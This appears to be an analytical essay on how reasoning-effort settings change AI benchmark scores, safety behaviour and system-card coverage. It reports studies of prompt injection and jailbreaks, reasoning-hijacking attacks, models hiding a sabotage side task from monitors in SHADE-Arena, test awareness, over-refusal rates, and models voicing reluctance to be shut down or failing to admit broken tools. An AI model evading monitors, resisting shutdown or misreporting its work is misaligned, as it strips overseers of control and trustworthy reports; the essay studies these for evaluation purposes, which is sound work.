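On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while the other three models with a score got between 17.9% and 21.3% at their highest effort level. One of them might have done better at a lower level, but its score would have to nearly double to overtake Fable 5.2. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the scores can't be used to rank the two models because each company's results come from different tasks.

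"Highest effort" also doesn't specify the mode. OpenAI sells a version called GPT-6 Astra Pro in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's notes don't mention it, so the Astra column presumably shows standard mode.

OpenAI used another rule in its September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra, where each score is "the maximum at any effort". Two numbers in the same column may come from different effort levels, and the table does not show which. For two tests, OpenAI took the Fable scores from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions, so the blank cells in those rows are not evidence of weakness.

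The prompt can differ too. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, similar to one it uses in Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test, but FrontierCode penalises this kind of excess. Astra scored 53.3% on the Main set, almost level with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The score fairly represents what a Codex user gets, but a developer who calls the API without such an instruction might get worse results.

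Showing a competitor's model at its top setting helps it in a comparison of scores but hurts it in a comparison of costs. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim, at the November 2026 launch, that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the chart "comical" because it shows Fable's cost at max "for no reason". He points out that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis index at max but ties with Astra at 62 when set to xhigh.

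OpenAI's model also has an expensive top level. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) reports that a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max, five times as much. If Fable's cost on Agents' Last Exam fell by the same factor from max to xhigh, Astra would cost 25% as much as Fable, rather than OpenAI's figure of 5%. Astra would still be much cheaper, though the gap in scores might change too.

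### When a model fails

A model that fails a task at medium effort may still be able to do it. Before concluding that it can't, a tester has to rule out that it needed more effort, more time, another tool or another try.

On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI's Astra table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. OpenAI notes that Sol's score is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using max would not face. With fewer limits and similar settings, Sol scored 11.5%, so anyone who relied on the 5.5% would have underestimated it by about half. If Astra's score stayed the same, its lead would shrink from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

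Chance also hides abilities. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails eight times in a row is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So a tester who makes eight attempts will see only failures two times out of three, while a user who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. This hardly matters for a harmless task, but it could matter a lot for a dangerous one.

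If a model scores about the same at every effort level, lack of thinking time is probably not the reason it fails, which a single failure can't show. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, the released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium, while the cost per task doubled, so a little more effort would probably not have solved the benchmark. But ARC Prize had no reliable result at high effort, and it did not repeat the 1,024 attempts per puzzle that OpenAI had used in December.

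A score that has plateaued can also rise again at a higher setting, as GPT-6 Astra's Intelligence Index score did at max after staying flat from high to xhigh. Even if a score stays flat all the way to max, a pro mode, a better harness or a different prompt might still raise it. Any conclusion about what a model can't do also applies only to the weights tested. In April 2025, it was reasonable to conclude from the evidence that o3 couldn't solve ARC-AGI-2, but not that language models in general couldn't. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on it 17 months later.

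The most consequential negative claim a developer makes is that a model falls short of a risk threshold. Supporting that claim requires results at every reasoning-effort level, many attempts per task, and a count of runs that ended in a timeout or a refusal.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, usually with the same harness, which it modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

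A shared harness keeps the comparison simple, but it may suit some models better than others. METR (2026) accepts that some factors will favour or disfavour particular models. Effort level is another such factor, and METR has not always used the highest one. Its early 2026 estimate for GPT-5.2 used high effort, although the model also had an xhigh setting. People often quote the results without any setting. For example, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, opens with the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

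If METR tested every model one effort level below its maximum, the estimates might all be somewhat low, but the trend could still be right. The trend becomes unreliable when the choice of level changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has a horizon of 4 hours at medium effort, and its successor six months later has 8 hours at medium and 12 at max. Measured at medium, horizons double in six months. If the tester switches to max for the new model, they seem to triple, which means doubling every 3.8 months.

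That faster trend is a fair measure of what AI can do by a certain date, since the 12 hours count whatever they cost. But it overstates how fast the weights are improving, because part of the growth comes from a larger budget. The AXRP interview discusses whether progress is due to the rising cost of running the models. Testing each new model at its predecessor's cost per task, as well as at its maximum, would help separate improvements in the weights from the effect of a larger budget.

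Effort level is one of several sources of uncertainty. METR notes that different conventions for timing the human experts could change a model's time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and at that pace the difference equals more than two months of progress. METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover public models, so they don't measure what a developer could do with an unreleased model and compute it doesn't sell to customers.

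### The case for and against the maximum

The best argument for reporting the maximum is that it shows what is possible. If only default scores counted, a company could make a model look harmless by choosing a low default. The maximum can also preview what ordinary users will soon have, because costs can fall quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

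The argument against reporting scores at the maximum setting is that most users never see that performance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores five points lower on the Intelligence Index at its default setting than at its maximum. ARC Prize objects that developers can "buy" accuracy with more computation, and that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". After testing o3 in 2024, it began to require cost figures alongside scores.

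A model's performance also has no natural maximum when a tester can keep adding attempts. OpenAI stopped at 1,024 attempts per puzzle, and nobody knows what o3 would have scored with 10,000. A maximum therefore means little without a stated budget.

For most purposes, a launch table should list the score at the default effort setting and the highest score, each with its cost. The tables for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no column for the default.

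## How safety behaviour changes with effort

Safety tests measure how often a model helps with a harmful request, refuses a harmless one, or obeys an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. Changing the effort setting can raise these rates, lower them or barely affect them, even though the weights stay the same. A safety result at one setting therefore can't replace a test at another.

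### Harmful requests and needless refusals

Safety tests need to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything avoids harmful compliance but is useless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured both with thinking on and off in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20B. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and generated 32 answers to each prompt in each mode. Four classifiers judged whether each answer was a refusal, and the study compared the majority outcome for each prompt.

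Between 70 and 97% of prompts had the same outcome with thinking on or off, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where thinking changed the outcome, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of request when thinking was on, while gpt-oss tended to refuse more of both. One weakness of the comparison is that gpt-oss has no official setting without reasoning, so its direct answers came from a mode that OpenAI doesn't offer.

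The models seemed to settle on an outcome very early. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%. Many requests are obviously fine or obviously harmful, so this result alone doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning and generated several answers from that point, and the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. When the models wrote sentences that leaned first one way and then the other, the outcome was already almost fixed in about 74% of cases.

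The effect of thinking on safety behaviour has changed direction between generations of Anthropic's models. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the first hybrid Claude made 45% fewer needless refusals than its predecessor in standard mode, but only 31% fewer with extended thinking. On one set of internal prompts, the older model refused needlessly 22.8% of the time and the new one 12.5% in standard mode. If the 31% reduction is from the same baseline, the rate with thinking was about 15.7%, so thinking made this model slightly more cautious. Answers that broke Anthropic's rules were about equally likely in both modes.

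In June 2026, Anthropic staff complained informally that Claude Sonnet 5 refused too often, "especially with thinking disabled". Anthropic's published rate of needless refusals through the API, 0.59%, can't confirm this because it combines results with and without thinking. The rate could be about 0.6% in each mode, or 0.1% with thinking and 1.1% without. The corresponding rate for Fable 5, 0.01%, covers only thinking mode, so part of the gap between the two models may come from the difference in mode.

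More effort helps most when a harmful purpose is hard to spot. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into pieces, so that a model could recognise the purpose only by combining them. They then tested gpt-oss-120b at its three effort levels and counted an answer as safe unless an automated judge gave it the highest score for harm:

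| Effort | Safe answers, pieces alone | Safe answers, pieces in a 64,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| low | 72% | 12% |
| medium | 91% | 40% |
| high | 92% | 63% |

When the same requests appeared in full, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers at least 98% of the time, even in the long texts. A tester who used only openly harmful requests could therefore have concluded that the model was safe, and would have seen little or no effect of effort.

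The setting also affects how the model ranks against others. In the main comparison of 15 models, gpt-oss-120b averaged 40% on the long texts, the same as its medium-effort result and well below GPT-5.1 (about 61%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 52%). At high effort it would have scored slightly above GPT-5.1, although the other models might also have done better with more reasoning.

### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

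A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model is working on, such as an email or a website. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) was the first large study of how reasoning affects both. It varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model to resist the attacks.

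Some of the tasks were artificial, so that an attack's success was unambiguous. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section, which the attacker used to push it towards the answer 42. With the attacker's resources held constant, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the models read websites with planted instructions.

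On one kind of task, however, a little more reasoning initially made the attack more successful. The attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, and a model that hardly reasoned couldn't do the extra multiplication. With somewhat more reasoning it could comply, and with even more it mostly resisted.

Extra reasoning also gave little protection on requests for harmful information. A program that kept rewording the request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between OpenAI's rules and the grader. The program could turn a request with an obviously bad purpose into a general question that the rules allowed, and the grader would still count the answer as a success for the attacker. If they are right, this test provides little evidence for or against robustness.

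They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of compute, without telling them which level they faced. The testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and then tried the prompts from the other levels on it:

| Compute level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

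The lowest level was clearly the weakest. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

A high effort setting doesn't guarantee this protection, because an attacker can try to make the model think less. One such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The developer can watch for these attacks by checking token counts for unusually short reasoning.

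Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models. They capped reasoning at a budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and if a model tried to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to keep it going. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. It also got better at protecting secrets in its prompt. The budget made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout.

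These gains disappear if the attacker can read the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the final answer, the share of injection tests that R1-Qwen-14B passed fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They give a simple argument for why length should matter here. If every token has at least a small probability p of revealing something forbidden, the probability that a text of L tokens reveals it somewhere is at least:

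1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.01%, an invented figure, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much the risk matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password in the reasoning is a leak if someone can read it, but a model that mentions a planted instruction and then ignores it has done no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, because some models use tools while they reason and could act on a planted instruction before they answer.

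Later attacks targeted the reasoning itself, and raising the effort setting hardly reduced their success. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks on gpt-oss models succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports success rates against GPT-5-mini of 76% at low effort and 68% at high, a difference of four prompts out of 50. The attack also succeeded less often at `minimal` than at low, which doesn't fit the idea that each step up in effort makes the model safer.

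### Prompt injection in a 2026 system card

The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has some of the clearest published results for one set of weights in two modes. Anthropic tested three models in three environments, with its additional safeguards switched off. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Environment | Sonnet 4.6, thinking / direct | Opus 4.8, thinking / direct | Sonnet 5, thinking / direct |
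|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12.71% / 45.26% | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% |
| Computer use | 12.0% / 14.4% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% |
| Web browsing | 50.7% / 47.3% | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% |

With Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate of attacks by more than half in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing. A company that turned thinking on for its browsing agent because of the coding result would have made that agent easier to attack.

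Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal, but it may be partly because the attacks came from different sources. An automated attacker trained on earlier models produced the coding attacks, while professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, produced the browsing attacks. If the red-teamers developed their attacks mainly against models that were thinking, those attacks might work best in that mode, but this is a guess.

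Some of the differences in the table are too small to be meaningful. The browsing test had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 12 of 1,290 attempts with thinking and 13 of 1,290 without. At least one attack succeeded in nine scenarios with thinking and in seven without, so counting scenarios reverses the order.

Safeguards outside the model can also hide a difference between modes. With Anthropic's safeguards on, one browsing attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 in either mode. A gap remained in coding, where 2.09% of attacks succeeded with thinking and 4.11% without. A customer using the product and a researcher studying the weights could therefore reach different conclusions about whether thinking matters.

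### Shutdown and honesty

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In one of several tasks unrelated to safety, they asked Claude Opus 4 to count two pieces of fruit but added irrelevant mathematics to the question. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned longer.

They also ran 15 sets of safety questions, including one about shutdown. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and must say whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% with the longest reasoning. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71 to 72%.

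The result for Sonnet 4 calls for some caution. Gema and colleagues singled out the shutdown questions because they showed a clear trend, while most other combinations of model and safety task were flat or noisy. They also asked for more reasoning with phrases such as "think harder", so the prompt's wording changed along with the length of the reasoning. And a model's multiple-choice answer about an imagined shutdown may not predict what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

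Readers could also disagree about whether the longer answers are worse. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference when it answered without reasoning, but with more reasoning it described a reluctance to be switched off and often expressed uncertainty about whether this was real or simulated. A developer who wants models to accept shutdown will prefer the short answers, but someone who thinks it is an open question whether the model has preferences might find the long ones more candid.

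More thinking seems to help when a model has to choose between honesty and deception. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models from several families chose the honest option more often when they had to reason before answering, and generally became more honest the longer they deliberated.

A model that is willing to tell the truth can still fail to notice that something is false. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a test of how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B judge sources with thinking on and off. In both modes, each model relied on sources with impossible statistics about as much as on sources with valid ones, with reliance scores differing by at most 0.03. Thinking changed how much a source's presentation influenced some models, but it didn't get any of them to check the numbers.

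### Reading the reasoning at different effort levels

Developers can look for signs of deception or sabotage in a model's reasoning, as long as the reasoning is readable and complete. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call these properties legibility (a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output).

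A model's reasoning can be long and still leave out the real reason for its answer. In February 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 30% of the time on MMLU questions and 19% of the time on the harder GPQA questions. *Think Before You Lie* describes a similar problem with deception. Raters who saw only the reasoning could identify about 97% of the cases that ended in an honest recommendation. They identified about 53% of those that ended in a deceptive one, little better than chance, even after nearly 1,000 words of reasoning.

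OpenAI has published tests that others can use to compare effort levels. One group, by Guan and colleagues, uses mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solution paths. A model that gets the right answer has presumably used one of these paths, so a judge checks whether the path appears in the reasoning. Anthropic ran these tests on Claude Mythos 5 and several earlier models at a range of effort levels and plotted the results against average reasoning length. Length matters because longer reasoning has more room to mention the path. Mythos 5 was about as easy to monitor as the other Claude models.

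Anthropic skipped another part of OpenAI's tests, in which testers change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reflects it. In earlier trials, the changes had affected recent Claude models' behaviour too little to give useful results.

Another risk is that a model could deliberately keep things out of its reasoning. To measure this, testers give it instructions such as avoiding a certain word while it thinks about a difficult question. In the UK AI Security Institute's test at `max` effort, Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. At high effort, a prompt tuned by the institute raised Mythos 5's score more than any other tested model's. A low score at one effort level may therefore only reflect a poor prompt.

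Access to the model's reasoning helped the monitor greatly in SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. At `max` effort, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 14.4% of the time when the monitor saw only the visible output. With an optimised prompt that kept the side task out of its reasoning, Mythos 5 succeeded 9.2% of the time even though the monitor could read everything.

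At low effort, there may be little reasoning to read. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 could often carry out both its main task and a harmful side task without written reasoning, though its attacks were then often less subtle. Lower effort could therefore make sabotage harder to spot in the model's reasoning but easier to spot in its actions. Watching actions is still not always enough. The model completed more than 60% of the side attacks against a weak monitor that watched its actions, and the monitor scored below 60% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

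Training, as well as effort, affects how readable the reasoning is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that training can make reasoning more useful to monitors. Training can also act on the reasoning by accident, as it did in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes because of technical errors.

### Three explanations

Extra reasoning does not make models consistently safer or less safe across these experiments. Its most consistent benefit is better resistance to planted instructions, especially when the model has a clear rule to follow, but even there Opus 4.8 is an exception. With openly harmful requests, the effect is mostly small or mixed. At least three mechanisms could produce these results, and they may work against each other.

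More reasoning may help a model apply its rules. Fu and colleagues found some support for this in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, with the split-up requests placed in texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Effort | Safe answers | Failed to recognise the harm | Noted the risk but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| high | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from recognising the harm more often. The model could usually piece together harmless requests of the same form, so the unsafe answers don't seem to come from a general failure to understand the text. The evidence is observational, so something else about high effort could have changed both the reasoning and the answer.

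This mechanism also works only if the model already has rules to follow. Wu and colleagues told their models in the prompt to ignore other instructions, and extra reasoning helped the models do so. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute improves robustness more in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. A model with poor safety training may therefore gain little from thinking longer.

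Extra reasoning can also make a model more capable of doing harm. The chance that a harmful request leads to a useful answer is:

P(harm) = P(complies) × P(succeeds, if it complies)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 20% of harmful requests at low effort and 10% at high effort, and that when it complies, its answers work 30% of the time at low effort and 80% at high effort. It then gives useful help with 6% of harmful requests at low effort and 8% at high effort, so it is more dangerous at high effort even though it refuses more often. The attack that needed a correct answer multiplied by seven is a harmless example of the same effect.

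Attackers may not get the full benefit of higher effort, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tended to lose more capability when jailbroken on benchmarks where reasoning helps most. The overhead of a complicated jailbreak might interfere with long chains of reasoning, but the paper did not test this.

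The modes may also have had different safety training. If a developer's examples of good refusals nearly all include long reasoning, for instance, the model may refuse less reliably when it answers directly. Behaviour learned in one mode could leak into the other and reduce the difference, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the direct mode of existing hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained Claude's effort levels, so outsiders can't rule out this explanation for the reversal in Opus 4.8.

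Safety training can change results as much as effort does. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version that had extra safety training. The share of safe answers to requests that had been split up rose from 34% to 82%, but needless refusals on another test rose from 1.6% to 41.2%. If one mode had received more of this training than the other, a difference in their results could be mistaken for a difference in how well the model reasons about safety.

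### An experiment to tell them apart

Most of the experiments above change the effort label or the mode and let the length of the reasoning change with it. To separate the two, a researcher could combine each label with both short and long reasoning. With gpt-oss, for example, they could cut high-effort reasoning off at the length the model normally uses at low effort, and extend low-effort reasoning by inserting "Wait". They would also need a copy of the model without refusal training, to measure how well it can do the harmful tasks when it always complies.

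| If the main cause is ... | Same length, different label | Same label, longer reasoning | Copy without refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| better use of the rules | little change | fewer harmful answers | not informative |
| more capability to do harm | little change | compliant answers work more often | more success with longer reasoning |
| different safety training | refusals change | little change | label makes little difference |

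Wu and colleagues' experiment already covers the middle column for refusals. Their software changed the length of the reasoning without switching to a different trained mode, so different safety training is unlikely to explain the better resistance to planted instructions.

The first column is harder to interpret because an effort label may change how a model reasons as well as how long. An answer based on interrupted reasoning may also be unsafe just because the model had not finished. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same effort examples and the same safety examples. In one copy, the safety examples would appear only with thinking on, and in the other they would be spread evenly over both modes. If only the first copy became less safe with thinking off, the placement of the safety examples would be the cause.

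Academic researchers can do all this with small open-weight models, but only the developers can do it with Claude and GPT, because they control the training and have the versions that don't refuse. Anthropic already uses such "helpful-only" versions to test for dangerous capabilities, so it could run them at several effort levels and publish the results alongside the finished model's refusal rates.

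## Which settings safety documents and laws cover

The title of a system card names a model, but each result in the card comes from that model at a particular setting. Only some cards state the setting for every test. The laws that now require such documents mostly define a model by how its developer trained it, so it can be unclear whether changing only the settings gives a developer new duties.

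### What the cards name and what they test

Anthropic tested its first hybrid model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both modes where it could. It ran its risk tests on six snapshots, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. To decide which safeguards the model needed, Anthropic used the highest score any variant achieved in each test. It ran its trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot and didn't repeat them on the final one, but it checked that the two snapshots' automated scores were in line.

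Combining the highest scores from different snapshots is cautious, but the result may not describe any real product. If one snapshot does best in biology and another in cybersecurity, no customer can buy a model that matches both scores. For decisions about safeguards, though, overestimating a model's capabilities is better than underestimating them.

The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a section on the new effort parameter, with a chart of coding accuracy against output tokens. But Anthropic's account of the release decision mentions only tests in standard and extended thinking modes, not effort levels. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the next level of AI research ability, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.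 With scores this close to the limit, a few extra points from a higher effort level could change the conclusion.

OpenAI organizes its system cards around named models. Its GPT-5 card deals mainly with `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, and covers the smaller models in an appendix. The two were apparently different models, so OpenAI had to test them separately. It found, for example, that `gpt-5-main` handled threatening hate speech worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The GPT-5.1 addendum also reports on Instant and Thinking separately. The *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only one model, `gpt-5.4-thinking`.

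A developer can also add to a system card after publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered one model when it came out on 3 September. Later that month OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then another on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A citation of "the GPT-6 Astra card" may therefore refer to a document about one model or to one about three models and a product.

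The settings in this card vary from test to test:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Setting given in the card |
|---|---|
| Respecting blocked commands, avoiding a planted target, honesty about coding work | maximum effort |
| Apollo Research's check for signs that the model knows it is in a test | xhigh and max |
| Autonomous attacks on a browser and an operating system | Ultra, with up to 64 subagents |
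| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | several effort levels |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks, health questions, refusal of biology requests | no effort level in the tables |

Readers can tell which reasoning-effort setting the model used when it declined to bypass a blocked command, but not when it refused a request about biological weapons.

The risk ratings apply to whole models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates Astra as High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level, and rates both as Critical for cybersecurity. Each rating covers every effort level of the model, whichever levels the testers used. This is safe if they tested the strongest level, but otherwise the rating covers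 abilities that nobody measured.

### Pro, ultra and Deep Think

OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests for `gpt-5-thinking-pro`. It considered the `gpt-5-thinking` results "strong proxies" because pro was the same model with extra parallel computation. Two months earlier, it had similarly referred users to the o3 card for o3-pro, on the grounds that the underlying model was the same. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

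The proxy argument is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI already treated `gpt-5-thinking` as High for biological and chemical risks, so a better score in pro mode would have changed the rating only if it reached the next level, Critical. But OpenAI did not put High-level cybersecurity safeguards in place for a general-purpose model until GPT-5.4 Thinking, released seven months after GPT-5. A stronger mode of GPT-5 could in principle have crossed the High threshold for cybersecurity while the tested mode stayed below it.

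A developer can estimate how far pro mode might go without running it. Suppose the mode runs the model k times and returns one of the k answers. It can then succeed on a task only if at least one of the runs succeeds, so on average:

pro score ≤ share of tasks solved at least once in k runs

On SRE-Bench, for example, a pro mode that picked one of four attempts by GPT-6 Astra could not be expected to beat the model's four-attempt score of 99.2%. A dangerous-capability test that counts any success in four attempts therefore covers this kind of pro mode too. This limit doesn't hold if the pro mode uses more attempts than the test, lets each attempt think for longer, or lets attempts build on one another's work. Only OpenAI knows which of these conditions apply to its pro mode.

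The GPT-6 Astra card has no section on pro mode, although OpenAI lists that mode among the model's features. OpenAI tested multi-agent work more thoroughly. In its hardest cybersecurity test, Astra worked in Codex at the Ultra setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

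The test measures what the model can do with a great deal of computation, which is the right thing to measure for a risk rating. OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent on the same targets, so the test doesn't show how much the subagents contributed.

In August 2025, Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also said it had used new reinforcement-learning techniques for Deep Think, but did not disclose whether it had the same weights as 2.5 Pro, so the card may describe a different model as well as a different mode. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google included extra cybersecurity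 tests of Deep Think mode in the main model card. Deep Think did worse than the ordinary mode on these tests once Google accounted for the cost of computation.

It is hard to find a case in which a higher effort level alone led to new tests, because new top levels have usually arrived with new models. OpenAI introduced `max` with GPT-5.6, for instance, which had a system card of its own. The closest precedent is the appendix on dots, which appeared 26 days after the original Astra card. Dots run on the same GPT-6 Astra but have a new time-budget setting that guides how long they work. OpenAI reran several of its alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year:

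| Share of runs with a failure | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year | Maximum reasoning, no time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 17.4% |
| Did not admit that search was broken | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The time budget made little difference to whether the model respected warnings. OpenAI cautions that the one-year figure may be low because the model spent less simulated time on the tasks. The results are reassuring, but OpenAI has them only because the new setting prompted it to test again.

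### The strongest setting and the usual one

A test of dangerous capabilities and a test of everyday behaviour answer different questions. A developer that wants to show that customers can't use its model to build a weapon has to rule this out at every setting they can choose. If the model can do it at `max`, success rates at lower levels are beside the point. With C(s) for the capability at setting s, what matters is:

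highest C(s) over all available settings s

For everyday behaviour, such as how often a model invents facts, what matters is the average over real use. If u(s) is the share of requests at setting s and r(s) is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is:

Σ u(s) × r(s)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of requests run at `low` effort and fail 3% of the time, 70% run at `medium` and fail 1% of the time, and 5% run at `max` and fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.75% + 0.70% + 0.025%, or about 1.5%. If the developer tested only `max`, its card would report 0.5%, about a third of the rate users experience.

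OpenAI found that Astra's improvement in factual accuracy over GPT-5.6 Sol was largest at very low reasoning settings. Testing only at maximum effort would have missed much of the improvement.

Most of the alignment results in the Astra card come from maximum effort, though the model's default is medium. The highest level is not always the hardest test of behaviour, since Astra failed the broken-search test less often at maximum reasoning than under any of the time budgets. Apollo Research, an independent group that looks for deception by AI models, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at `xhigh` and 50.6% at `max`. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which is a reason to be wary of alignment tests at `max`. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against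 the model's alignment.

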